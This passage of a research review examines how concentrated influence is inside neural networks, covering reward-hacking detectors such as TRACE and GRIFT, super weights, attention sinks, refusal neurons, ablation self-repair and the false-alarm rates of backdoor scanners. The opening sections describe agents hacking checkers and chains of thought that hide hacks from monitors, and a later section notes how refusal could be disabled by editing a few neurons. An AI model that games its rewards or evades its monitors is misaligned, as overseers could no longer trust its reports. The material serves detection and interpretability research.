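In the encoder trained without reasoning, tool calls accounted for 64 per cent of the total effect (ignoring signs), terminal output for 20 per cent and the task description for 17 per cent. These are totals for each kind of item, so they do not show that a few tool calls dominated. A transcript has many tool calls but only one task description, which had the largest effect per item. However, the task description is the same for hacked and honest runs of a task, so it cannot distinguish them. The useful evidence came from commands that inspected the checking program. The detector missed many hacks that began with ordinary commands for listing and reading files.

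Belenky and colleagues also measured where the effect fell within a run, using the encoder that could read the reasoning. In hacked runs, about 54 per cent of the effect fell in the first fifth of the transcript, compared with 20 per cent if it were spread evenly. Agents typically examined the checking program before exploiting it. In honest runs, the average effect was close to zero throughout.

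This comes closest to comparing concentration in hacked and honest runs, but it compares the size of the effects, not how they are distributed across actions. Suppose three actions in a hacked run have effects of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and three in an honest run have effects of 0.06, 0.02 and 0.02. The honest effects are ten times smaller, but each action's share of the total is the same, so the effective number is 2.3 in both runs. Positive and negative effects in honest runs may also cancel in the average.

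The effects also show only which actions led the detector to flag cheating. The agent's decision to cheat may have depended on something else in its prompt or activations.

The detector did not depend heavily on one action. In a test on 442 transcripts, deleting the most influential action from each lowered the AUROC from 0.965 to 0.916, and deleting the five most influential lowered it to 0.920. But the detector can still rely on shortcuts. In a short sequence of tokens that the researchers constructed, changing one token raised the detector's estimated probability of a hack from 0.3 to 88 per cent.

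### Answering before the reasoning is finished

A language model that has found a loophole can write a plausible chain of thought before answering that has little to do with its answer, so a monitor that reads the text may miss the hack. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called TRACE, based on the idea that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem.

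TRACE cuts the chain of thought short at several points and forces the model to answer immediately. For mathematics problems, it samples five answers at each point and calculates the share that earn the reward. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of this share against the fraction of reasoning kept. The score is close to 1 if the model can earn the reward from the start, and close to 0 if it needs nearly all of its reasoning.

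The researchers trained models on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one task, the prompt gave the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In another, the program that checked answers accepted any negative number, and some models learned to solve the problem normally and then add a minus sign. TRACE could detect this because the models also gave negative answers when forced to stop early.

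TRACE classifies an answer as hacked if its score is above the average for the model before training. On answers from a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to use the disguised answers, TRACE's F1 was close to 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning. On programming problems with the solution in the prompt, TRACE's F1 was about 0.6, compared with below 0.1 for reading the reasoning. When only some of the training problems had a loophole, TRACE's F1 was still above 0.8. Grouping answers by their TRACE scores also helped a language model discover the disguised answers without being told about them.

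TRACE measures how early the answer becomes available, not how concentrated influence is. The four invented cases in the table show the difference. Each quarter of the reasoning counts as one item, and its influence is how much it raises the average reward.

| Average reward after 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the reasoning | TRACE score | Effective number of quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 | 1 |
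| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | None has any influence |

In the first two cases, all the influence comes from one quarter of the reasoning, so it is equally concentrated, but the TRACE scores differ widely. An honest model that solves a problem through one insight at the end would look like the second case. In the last case, the reasoning contributes nothing, and TRACE cannot show whether the answer came from one item in the prompt or from general knowledge.

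Wang, Joshi and colleagues used a more direct test to label the hacked answers. They replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed. A failure showed that the answer depended on the hint, but they did not measure how much it depended on other parts of the prompt.

An easy question can produce the same curve as a hack. A model asked for 7 × 8 can answer 56 with no written reasoning, so its TRACE score is 1. Using the untrained model's average as the threshold corrects for questions that were easy from the start, but training may make other questions easy without teaching the model to cheat. In the TRACE experiments, scores for honestly trained models stayed flat, but the problems were chosen to be hard.

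Wang, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE is unsuitable for questions that a model can answer in one step or guess from the options. They also warn that training may teach a model to keep writing after it has found the answer, which would raise its score even on honest work. They suggest measuring this increase on questions known to have no loophole.

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) later supported the concern about guessing. It tested TRACE on multiple-choice logic questions, where a model can earn the reward by picking the right option despite faulty reasoning. TRACE had an F1 of about 60 per cent, and the paper's own method, GRIFT, had about 80 per cent. GRIFT calculates how training on each chain of thought would change selected weights, compresses the result into a short vector and sorts the vectors into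 two groups. Someone then inspects 16 examples from each group to decide which group contains the hacks. GRIFT rescales every vector to the same length and compares directions, so it doesn't measure concentration either.

### Comparing concentration in hacked and honest answers

None of these studies compares a concentration index between hacked and honest runs. Belenky and colleagues measure how influence is distributed over a transcript, but only for their detector. The scorecard in *IR³* provides the contributions needed to calculate an index, but the paper uses them to find unusual features. *Causal Reward Adjustment* also selects features by how much they differ between groups. TRACE measures low effort. The activation monitors and GRIFT detect hacking from internal signals, but they don't measure how many parts of the model the hacking depends on.

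Researchers could use the scorecard to compare the effective number of features for hacked and honest answers to the same prompts. They would choose pairs with similar lengths and total scores. Otherwise, a difference might arise only because longer answers activate different features.

The result would still depend on the autoencoder. The autoencoder in *IR³* keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each answer, so the effective number cannot exceed that limit. It also split length bias into 22 features. If these contributed equally, the effective number would be 22, but counting them as one cue would make it 1.

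## Weights, tokens and directions that healthy models depend on

Comparing hacked and honest runs would require a baseline, because influence can be extremely concentrated even in ordinary language models with no planted rule or faulty reward. In the most extreme known cases, a model depends heavily on a single weight. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing one weight from Llama-7B, an early Meta model with about 7 billion weights, did far more damage than removing the 7,000 largest of the others.

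### Super weights

Setting this weight to zero lowered the model's average score on seven standard tests from 70.1 to 35.1 per cent, roughly what guessing would give. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. Setting the 7,000 other weights to zero lowered the score only to 69.2 per cent and raised perplexity to 6.1.

Yu and colleagues call such a number a super weight. Most of the models they examined had no more than three, and the most any model had was six. Removing Llama-7B's super weight shifted its predictions towards common words and punctuation that carry little meaning. The probability of "the" roughly doubled, and that of a comma rose tenfold. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent. With the super weight removed, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0 per cent.

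Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the removal experiment on ten models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (July 2026). They used locations from the original paper for five models, and for the other five they zeroed the two largest weights in the matrices where super weights usually occur. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on four-option school science questions, where guessing gives about 25 per cent.

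| Model | How the weights were chosen | Number zeroed | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Original locations | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | Original locations | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | Original locations | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Original locations | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Original locations | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
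| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Largest weights | 2 | 8.9 → 8.9 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Largest weights | 2 | 9.5 → 9.5 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Largest weights | 2 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Largest weights | 2 | 12.2 → 12.2 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Largest weights | 2 | 24.1 → 24.0 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

Qwen and Gemma, in the lower half of the table, may still have super weights, because size is a poor way to find them. Llama-7B's super weight is not its largest weight, and the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are bigger than those in OLMo-1B (1.20 against 0.83). Yu and colleagues found super weights by looking for spikes in activations, and nobody has reported doing that for these five models.

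Subramanian and colleagues ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 random Wikipedia passages, and the same nine weights produced the largest spikes every time. The dependence therefore doesn't come from unusual inputs.

The weights a model depends on can be the wrong ones to train. When the team trained only the 100 to 8,192 highest-ranked weights in OLMo-1B, accuracy on the science questions fell from 61 per cent to about 25 per cent. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices raised accuracy to 64 per cent, though they tried this only once.

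Other weights can also take over the function of a super weight. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* describes deleting a super weight from OLMo-1B and then training a small patch to one row of the damaged matrix. The patch recovered about 93 per cent of the lost performance through many small changes, without restoring the deleted weight's original value.

Influence can be just as unequal among larger units. Mixture-of-experts models have many alternative MLPs, called experts, and send each token through a few of them. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of these experts are pivotal.

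### How one weight produces a massive activation

A super weight belongs to the last matrix of an MLP, usually in an early layer. Each value in the MLP's output is a sum,

yⱼ = Wⱼ₁x₁ + … + Wⱼₙxₙ

where x₁ to xₙ are the MLP's internal activations and W is the matrix. If an activation and the weight that multiplies it are both unusually large, their product dominates. An activation of 400 and a weight of 2.5, for example, contribute 1,000 to a sum whose other terms may come to less than 10. The search method follows from this. A spike in the matrix's input gives the super weight's column and a spike in its output gives the row, so one prompt is enough to locate it.

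The resulting output is a massive activation. According to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), a model typically has fewer than ten of these, each a few orders of magnitude larger than the other activations.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain why the spike is so large. In most current language models, an MLP multiplies two different projections of the same input, so its output can grow with the square of the input. For the few affected values it is approximately

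output ≈ λ(s · h)²

where h is the input vector, s is one particular direction and λ is a large constant. If λ is 50, an input with a component of 0.2 along s produces an output of 2, while an input with a component of 8 produces 3,200. In Llama-2-7B this happens in the second layer, the same layer in which Yu and colleagues had located that model's super weight.

The first token of a text nearly always sets off the spike, whatever that token is. Sun and colleagues put each token in a model's vocabulary in first position and found that over 98 per cent produced massive activations in all seven models they tested. The first token can attend only to itself, so each early attention layer applies the same transformation to it in every text, which moves its vector towards s. Full stops and line breaks can also set off the spike.

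The spike then stays in the residual stream, because most of the values that later layers add are hundreds of times smaller. One or a few of the last layers cancel it by adding values of the opposite sign. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) reports that the layers in between can also write to the spike's direction, so they could cancel it too, but their inputs are almost insensitive to that direction.

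Before each attention or MLP step, the model rescales the vector to a standard length:

normalised h = √d × h / ‖h‖

Here d is the number of values in the vector. If a vector has 4,096 values, one of them 1,000 and the rest 1, its length is about 1,002, so rescaling changes the large value to 63.9 and each of the others to 0.064. The rescaled vector keeps very little of the information that distinguished this token from others, and it is almost the same for every text. The massive activation therefore works like a constant that the model adds to its calculations.

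In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied a concentration index to this process. For each token, they squared the values in its vector, divided each square by the total to get its share, and added up the squares of those shares. The result is the inverse of the effective number. In Qwen3-4B, the gap in this index between the first token and the rest peaked in the layer where the massive activation appears. An auditor who used the index to find the most concentrated layer in a healthy model would probably pick that one.

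Massive activations explain only part of the damage from deleting a super weight. In Llama-7B, deleting the weight shrank the massive activation by 75 per cent. Restoring the activation while leaving the weight at zero recovered about two-fifths of the lost accuracy, so the weight also acts through other tokens.

A good model may not need massive activations, even though trained models that have them depend on them. Sun and colleagues trained several versions of a model with 7 billion parameters. An extra normalisation step at the end of each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a model with 1.4 billion parameters that avoided the usual outliers because its developers used a different optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights.

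### Attention sinks

The token with the massive activation is usually also an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7 per cent of all attention, averaged over layers, and 83 per cent in one layer. In the backdoored BERT models, the trigger received only 12.5 per cent on average, so a detector using that threshold would also flag ordinary text.

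A token can receive a lot of attention and still have little influence. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vector, which holds the information an attention head copies, is much smaller than those of other tokens. If a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and another token a weight of 0.1, and their value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 10, their contributions are 0.09 and 1. The first token then supplies about 8 per cent of what the head copies, despite receiving 90 per cent of the attention.

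The usual explanation starts from the rule that a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the head has to put its attention somewhere even if no token is relevant. The first token is a safe default because its key vector hardly varies between texts and its value vector is small. When a model that has learned this default processes a long stream of text, deleting the first few tokens from its memory makes its output collapse.

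*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model would need such a default so often. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors could become too alike to be useful. A head that attends to the sink adds almost nothing, which limits the mixing. Sun and colleagues suggest that sinks also bias some heads towards nearby words.

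If attention sinks mainly let a head do nothing, giving the head another way to do nothing should make them unnecessary. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) tested a design that multiplies each head's output by learned gates, which are numbers that depend on the current token and are often close to zero. Models trained this way on 3.5 trillion tokens had no attention sink. Sun and colleagues also found that such gates removed sinks with little effect on perplexity, while gates that ignored the context did not remove them.

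But the rule about weights adding up to 1 cannot be the whole explanation. Mamba models have no attention heads, but researchers can rewrite their calculations as a table of how much each token draws on earlier ones. In *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026), the first token's share in this table rose with depth in Falcon-Mamba-7B until it dominated nearly all the others.

According to one recent analysis, described in the literature review of *BOS Summary* (2026), the sink in models that handle both images and text holds information about the whole scene and affects the output. An auditor who excluded every sink from a concentration score could therefore discard real influence.

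Shi and colleagues weakened the massive activation's effect on attention by masking some of the values that feed into it, which reduced the attention sinks without removing them. In one test on Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points on five benchmarks. The gains are small, but they suggest that concentration is usually somewhat higher than the model needs.

### Heads that retrieve facts

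Some attention heads, called "retrieval heads", specialise in copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) describes the standard way to find them. Researchers hide a sentence in a long, irrelevant text, ask the model a question that the sentence answers, and score each head by how consistently it copies the sentence's words into the answer.

Removing retrieval heads harms a model much more than removing other heads. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) tested a model that reads documents as images as well as text. Switching off its retrieval heads cut its score on questions about long documents from 48.2 to 5.7 per cent, while switching off randomly chosen heads cut it to 32.2 per cent. On questions about slides, the score fell from 71.2 to 8.9 per cent without the retrieval heads and to 52.6 per cent without randomly chosen ones. The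 researchers had identified the heads on artificial haystack tasks, so the model's dependence on them carried over to more realistic questions.

The copying score misses heads that help a model paraphrase a passage or reason about it, so a model probably needs more components for retrieval than the score identifies. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads* also notes that heads found with this score do not generalise well between domains.

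Developers can use this specialisation in training. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) trained a model on pairs of answers, taking the less-preferred answer in each pair from a copy of the model with its retrieval heads switched off. This gave better overall results on long texts than switching off the same number of other heads in the copy.

### Directions and neurons that control refusal

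Refusing harmful requests also depends on a small part of the network. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) lists refusal among the behaviours that other researchers have traced to subspaces, which are small sets of directions in a model's activations. *Tripwire* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that removing fewer than 0.6 per cent of the neurons in a layer is enough to break a model's safety training.

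Conversely, *Tripwire* tests whether activating a few neurons is enough to cause a refusal. The researchers selected neurons that responded more to harmful requests than to ordinary ones, excluding those that also responded strongly to exam questions. They then held the selected neurons at their average activation on harmful requests. They used 2,500 of about 1.06 million neurons (0.24 per cent) in Qwen2.5-7B and 5,000 of 3.5 million (0.14 per cent) in Qwen2.5-32B.

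Across four models, this lowered the average success rate of attempts to trick the model into harmful answers to at most 2 per cent. Scores on a test of general conversation fell by 0.5 to 5.3 per cent. The researchers contrast this with methods that try to erase harmful knowledge. Those methods have to alter many more neurons because the knowledge is spread across the network, while a refusal needs only one steady signal. Anyone who can edit the weights can also more easily disable a behaviour that depends on so few components.

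### Training models to be concentrated

In these examples, concentration was a by-product of training, but some developers train for it deliberately. The training penalty in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* favors a high Gini coefficient and was meant for cases with little data. The researchers trained networks on only 100 patients to predict ten-year survival from 35 kinds of medical information. Across 200 repetitions, networks with the penalty relied on fewer inputs and predicted survival more accurately than networks with standard weight penalties. With so few patients, a network that uses every input can easily fit chance patterns that don't hold for other patients.

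The same paper also improved a model by spreading influence out. To predict how leukaemia cells would respond to drugs, the researchers penalised differences in influence between genes known to interact. Without the penalty, a network can rely on just one gene from a group that varies together. The penalty made predictions more accurate with the real list of interactions but not with a randomised one, so the right amount of concentration depended on what was known about the problem.

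Training can also concentrate influence without a direct reward. Kazmierczak and colleagues derived the training signal for one layer of their concept-based image classifier:

signal for input i = error × wᵢ × (xᵢ − output)

Here wᵢ is the current weight of input i and xᵢ is its value. An input with a weight of 0.005 gets a signal 100 times weaker than an equally informative one with a weight of 0.5. Inputs with larger weights early on therefore gain weight faster, while the weights of the rest hardly change.

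Concentration can make a model easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI trained language models with most of their weights fixed at zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so researchers can trace the small circuit behind a behaviour. A high concentration score for such a model would reflect its design.

Huang and Hahn use concentration to judge a description of a model without changing the model. Their method rotates the activation space and divides it into subspaces that might each hold one kind of information, such as the previous word. To test the division, they replace one subspace's contents with those from another input and measure how much the output changes. If the information lies in one subspace, replacing its contents should have a large effect, and replacing the contents of the others should have almost none.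 They measure how concentrated these effects are with the Gini coefficient and, after looking at examples, treat a value above 0.6 as satisfactory.

In five tests on GPT-2, their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random division and 0.56 for one based on sparse-autoencoder features. The network and its calculations were the same in all three cases, so the difference came entirely from how the researchers divided the activations.

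Adversarial training on altered pictures has a clearer effect on where influence lies than on how concentrated it is. In *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026) compared CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to adversarially trained versions. They trained a decoder to predict each model's representation of a picture from a viewer's brain scan, then masked parts of the picture to see which ones affected how well the prediction matched the representation.

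Influence was widely spread in every version, as measured by entropy over all pixels. The versions differed in entropy only after the researchers merged neighbouring pixels into larger regions, which lowered it for the adversarially trained versions but hardly changed it for standard CLIP. The most influential 1 per cent of pixels barely overlapped between standard CLIP and the others. The maps don't show that either pattern is healthier, because Bok and colleagues found no clear statistical evidence that standard CLIP relied more on backgrounds, and the maps depend on the brain decoder as well as the image model.

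### Dependence on ordinary inputs

An auditor can find the parts that healthy language models depend on without knowing a secret trigger. They can find a super weight or an attention sink using any passage of text, retrieval heads using a long document, and the neurons behind refusal using a harmful request. In a backdoored BERT model, by contrast, some heads shift their attention only when a particular neutral word appears.

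Researchers can also explain, at least in part, what each of these weights, tokens and heads does. Attention sinks absorb attention that a head doesn't need to place elsewhere, and retrieval heads copy words from a document into an answer. Super weights are less fully explained, since restoring the massive activation they produce repairs less than half of the damage caused by removing them.

These two properties help distinguish healthy concentration from a backdoor, but not from a shortcut. The classifier that recognises horses by a source tag has both, since its dependence on the tag is visible on ordinary photographs and has a function that is easy to name.

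## Errors in concentration scores and what an alarm is worth

Most of the evidence that models depend on super weights or retrieval heads comes from removing them and measuring the damage. Heavy damage is fairly clear evidence of dependence, but light damage is harder to interpret because other components may compensate for the removal and hide part of the damage. A correctly calculated concentration score can therefore still be misleading.

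### Components that make up for a removal

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters as it recalled facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They disabled one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with what it produced on a different prompt. When they disabled a middle layer, later layers restored about 70 per cent of its lost contribution to the answer's logit. At that rate, removing a layer that normally adds 2.0 to the logit would lower the logit by only 0.6.

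Part of this self-repair came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLPs that normally suppress the leading answer but now suppressed it less. Dropout during training can't be the cause, because the developers trained this model without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads in several model families. They compared how much a head adds directly to the right token's logit with how much that logit falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a useful head improved the prediction. An auditor therefore can't correct removal scores by multiplying them all by a constant.

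Possibly 30 per cent of the repair came from the model's last normalisation step. Removing a head's output usually shortens the final vector, so rescaling it to the standard length enlarges everything that remains. If rescaling enlarges the rest by 2 per cent, a logit of 15 gains 0.3 even though no other component has changed.

Self-repair can hide almost all of a group's importance. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three "name mover" heads copy the right name, Mary, to the end of the text. The margin between the right and wrong names was originally 2.57, and removing all three heads changed it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

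To find such backups, the researchers scored each remaining head by how much its importance grows:

growth = effect of removing the head after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

The score separated the eight known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Gong and colleagues also proved that any score that examines components one by one in the intact model may be unable to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method needs only a few runs per head, but the analyst must already know the main heads. When they started from other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40.

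Some of the components that seem to step in may have been active all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four language models whether statements were true or false. They then gradually changed the signal in the one or two neurons that mattered most to the verdict, and measured how the contribution of later components changed. Over the normal range of the signal, most followed a straight line:

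contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the main neurons carry their normal signal, 0 when they carry no information about truth and −1 when they carry the signal for the opposite verdict. The slope γ is fixed, and "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the main neurons. If own is 0.5 and γ is −2, the component contributes −1.5 in the intact model (λ = 1) and +0.5 once the signal is gone (λ = 0). The contribution rises only because the component has stopped opposing the main neurons, though it can look as if the component switched on to help. Of 81 later components, 52 had a reliably negative slope and 16 a reliably positive one.

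A removal score can understate a neuron's contribution if another component compensates only after the removal. Suppose a neuron adds 4 to the output and a later component always subtracts 2 in response. Removing the neuron also stops the subtraction, so the output falls by 2, which is the neuron's correct net effect. If a dormant backup instead supplies 2 only after the removal, the output also falls by 2, but the neuron was contributing the full 4 in the intact model. An auditor can tell the two cases apart by checking what the later component does before the removal.

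*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads one at a time from Pythia-410M, a small language model. As the heads were removed, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copying suppressed it less. By the tenth removal, the suppression had almost disappeared, so reducing it further could do little to offset more removals.

### Two cues that hide each other

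Two cues can also hide each other's influence without any component changing its behaviour, as the redundant tokens of a backdoor's trigger do. Suppose the agency that supplied the lynx photographs puts a watermark and a coloured border on each one. A classifier's "lynx" score is 1 if it detects the watermark, the border or both, plus 0.1 if the animal has tufted ears. The table shows the scores for a picture with all three features.

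| Item | Fall when removed alone | Rise when added alone to a blank picture |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 0 | 1 |
| Border | 0 | 1 |
| Ear tufts | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The removal scores give the ear tufts all the influence, so the effective number is 1 and the auditor would conclude that the classifier relies entirely on the animal. The addition scores give the watermark and border 48 per cent each and the ear tufts 5 per cent, so the effective number is 2.2.

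Adding one feature at a time fails in the opposite case, when the classifier needs both the watermark and the border. Adding either one alone does nothing, but removing either one lowers the score by 1. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) makes the same point about components inside a model. Corrupting components one at a time finds both inputs to an "A and B" rule, and restoring them one at a time finds both inputs to an "A or B" rule.

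*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports that most automated methods for finding circuits only corrupt components, and so cannot recover a complete "or" rule. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) shows this on a toy model with two heads, either of which is enough. One method tests connections in turn and discards any that make no difference. It discards the first head it tests because the second is still there, then keeps the second because the first is gone, so the order of testing decides which head appears in the circuit. Another method missed both heads.

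Testing heads in pairs would solve the problem for two redundant cues, but 1,000 heads form 499,500 pairs, and some behaviours have more than two redundant causes. Influence functions have the same weakness when they score training texts one by one, and controlled evaluations have also found errors in their rankings.

### How the unit changes the count

Even with perfect removal scores, the effective number depends on whether the auditor counts directions or neurons. A feature's direction might have equal components of 1/64 along 4,096 neurons. If the model's output depends only on the activation along that direction, the effective number is 1 for directions and 4,096 for neurons, and each neuron has less than 0.03 per cent of the influence.

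The choice of units matters in real models too. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". They divided the same MLPs into either neuron activations or the values that each MLP adds to the residual stream, and found circuits about 100 times smaller with activations. An MLP's last matrix spreads each neuron's activation over many output values, so one influential neuron can look like many influential outputs.

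With a better attribution method, about 200 activations were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly. Even this number depends on the counting convention, because the researchers counted the same neuron at two token positions as two activations.

Sparse autoencoders don't provide a neutral unit either. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger autoencoder might learn nine features, one for each combination, and use a single feature for the same square. If the model's answer depends equally on blue and square, switching to the larger autoencoder reduces the effective number of features from 2 to 1, even though the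 model hasn't changed.

Larger autoencoders can also raise the count. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split in a larger autoencoder into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text. In their own experiments on GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, larger autoencoders also captured information that smaller ones had missed. They recommend trying several sizes. For an auditor, a concentration score that holds across sizes is better evidence than a score from a single size.

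### A direction that worked where neurons did not

The difference between neurons and directions also appeared in an experiment on a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text. Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, used Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge earthquake damage from photographs of 65 buildings, 37 of them unsafe. The model flagged only 10 of the unsafe buildings and none of the other 28.

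Zhou tested whether a representation of fear could make the model more cautious. Zhou used photographs of emotional scenes without damaged buildings to select 256 neurons that responded to fear and to calculate the average difference in activations between frightening and neutral scenes. This difference gave a direction in each of three layers. The table shows how each intervention changed recall, the share of unsafe buildings that the model flagged.

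| Intervention | Change in recall | Net change in unsafe buildings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling the 256 neurons' activations | +0.027 | +1 |
| Setting the 256 neurons to zero | +0.027 | +1 |
| Adding a random direction of the same length | +0.054 | +2 |
| Adding the fear direction | +0.486 | +18 |

The neurons did matter for the task Zhou used to select them. Setting them to zero reduced recognition of frightening scenes by 12.9 percentage points and hardly affected recognition of other emotions. An auditor who tested only these neurons on the buildings would have concluded that the fear representation had no influence there.

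The comparison doesn't isolate the difference between neurons and directions, because only 51 of the 256 neurons were in the three layers where Zhou added the direction, and the interventions differed in strength. Zhou also chose both the neurons and the direction for their relation to fear, so the result doesn't show how many neurons the model's normal hazard judgments depend on. Adding the direction lowered the model's threshold for calling a building unsafe but didn't help it recognise damage, and the model also flagged 10 safe buildings as unsafe.

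### A circuit that survived but gave the wrong answer

Finding the expected components in place doesn't show that they still do the same job. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30 per cent of GPT-2's MLP neurons, chosen by the size of their weights, without retraining the model. All 26 attention heads in the name-completion circuit were intact, but accuracy at choosing the right name fell from 94.8 to 17.7 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

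After pruning, the name mover heads still copied names, but copied the wrong one. One head gave 65 per cent of its attention to the wrong name and 5 per cent to the right one. The name movers' combined contribution to the margin fell from +3.576 to −1.102. Faumi and Sumanathilaka's explanation is that pruning had corrupted the information from the MLPs that these heads depend on to find the right name.

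A concentration index would barely have changed with the reversal, because shares ignore signs. Among the circuit's four main groups of heads, the name movers' share of the reported contributions fell only from 55 per cent before pruning to 51 per cent after it, and the effective number of groups rose only from 2.4 to 2.8. Perplexity was also misleading. This model scored 74.6, which is better than the 140.1 of a model that had lost 30 per cent of its attention heads at random, yet the second model chose the right name twice as often.

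GPT-2 is small, and pruning without retraining is unusually harsh, so the reversal may be less common in larger or retrained models. An auditor can guard against it by keeping the signs of the scores alongside the shares.

### How many alarms are true

Even a detector with accurate scores can produce mostly false alarms if the fault is rare. If a share p of models have a backdoor, the detector catches a share c of them and it wrongly flags a share f of clean models, then

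share of alarms that are true = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Microsoft's scanner for trigger words caught 36 of 41 backdoored models (88 per cent) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. If an auditor used it to scan 10,000 models, of which 100 had a backdoor, it would find 88 of them at that rate. If it also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the 9,900 clean models, it would raise 99 false alarms, and only 88 of its 187 alarms, or 47 per cent, would be true.

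Nobody knows whether the false-alarm rate is as low as 1 per cent. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 13 clean models is (1 − f)¹³, which is 5 per cent when f is about 21 per cent. The test is therefore compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with any rate up to about 21 per cent. At that rate, the scan would produce more than 2,000 false alarms, and only 4 per cent of alarms would be true.

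| Share of models with a backdoor | True alarms if 0.1% of clean models are flagged | If 1% are flagged | If 21% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% | 81% |
| 10% | 99% | 91% | 32% |
| 1% | 90% | 47% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 47% | 8% | 0.4% |

The top row resembles many research tests, in which about half the models have a backdoor. A public collection of models is probably closer to the lower rows, though nobody has measured what share of its models have backdoors. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1 per cent, researchers would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

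The catch rate may not hold for other backdoors either. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured it on models that all had the same trigger. Their scanner also needs the model to leak training data, and the model that Haselhorst and colleagues tested leaked hardly any. If the catch rate were half as high, 31 per cent of alarms would be true in the example with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

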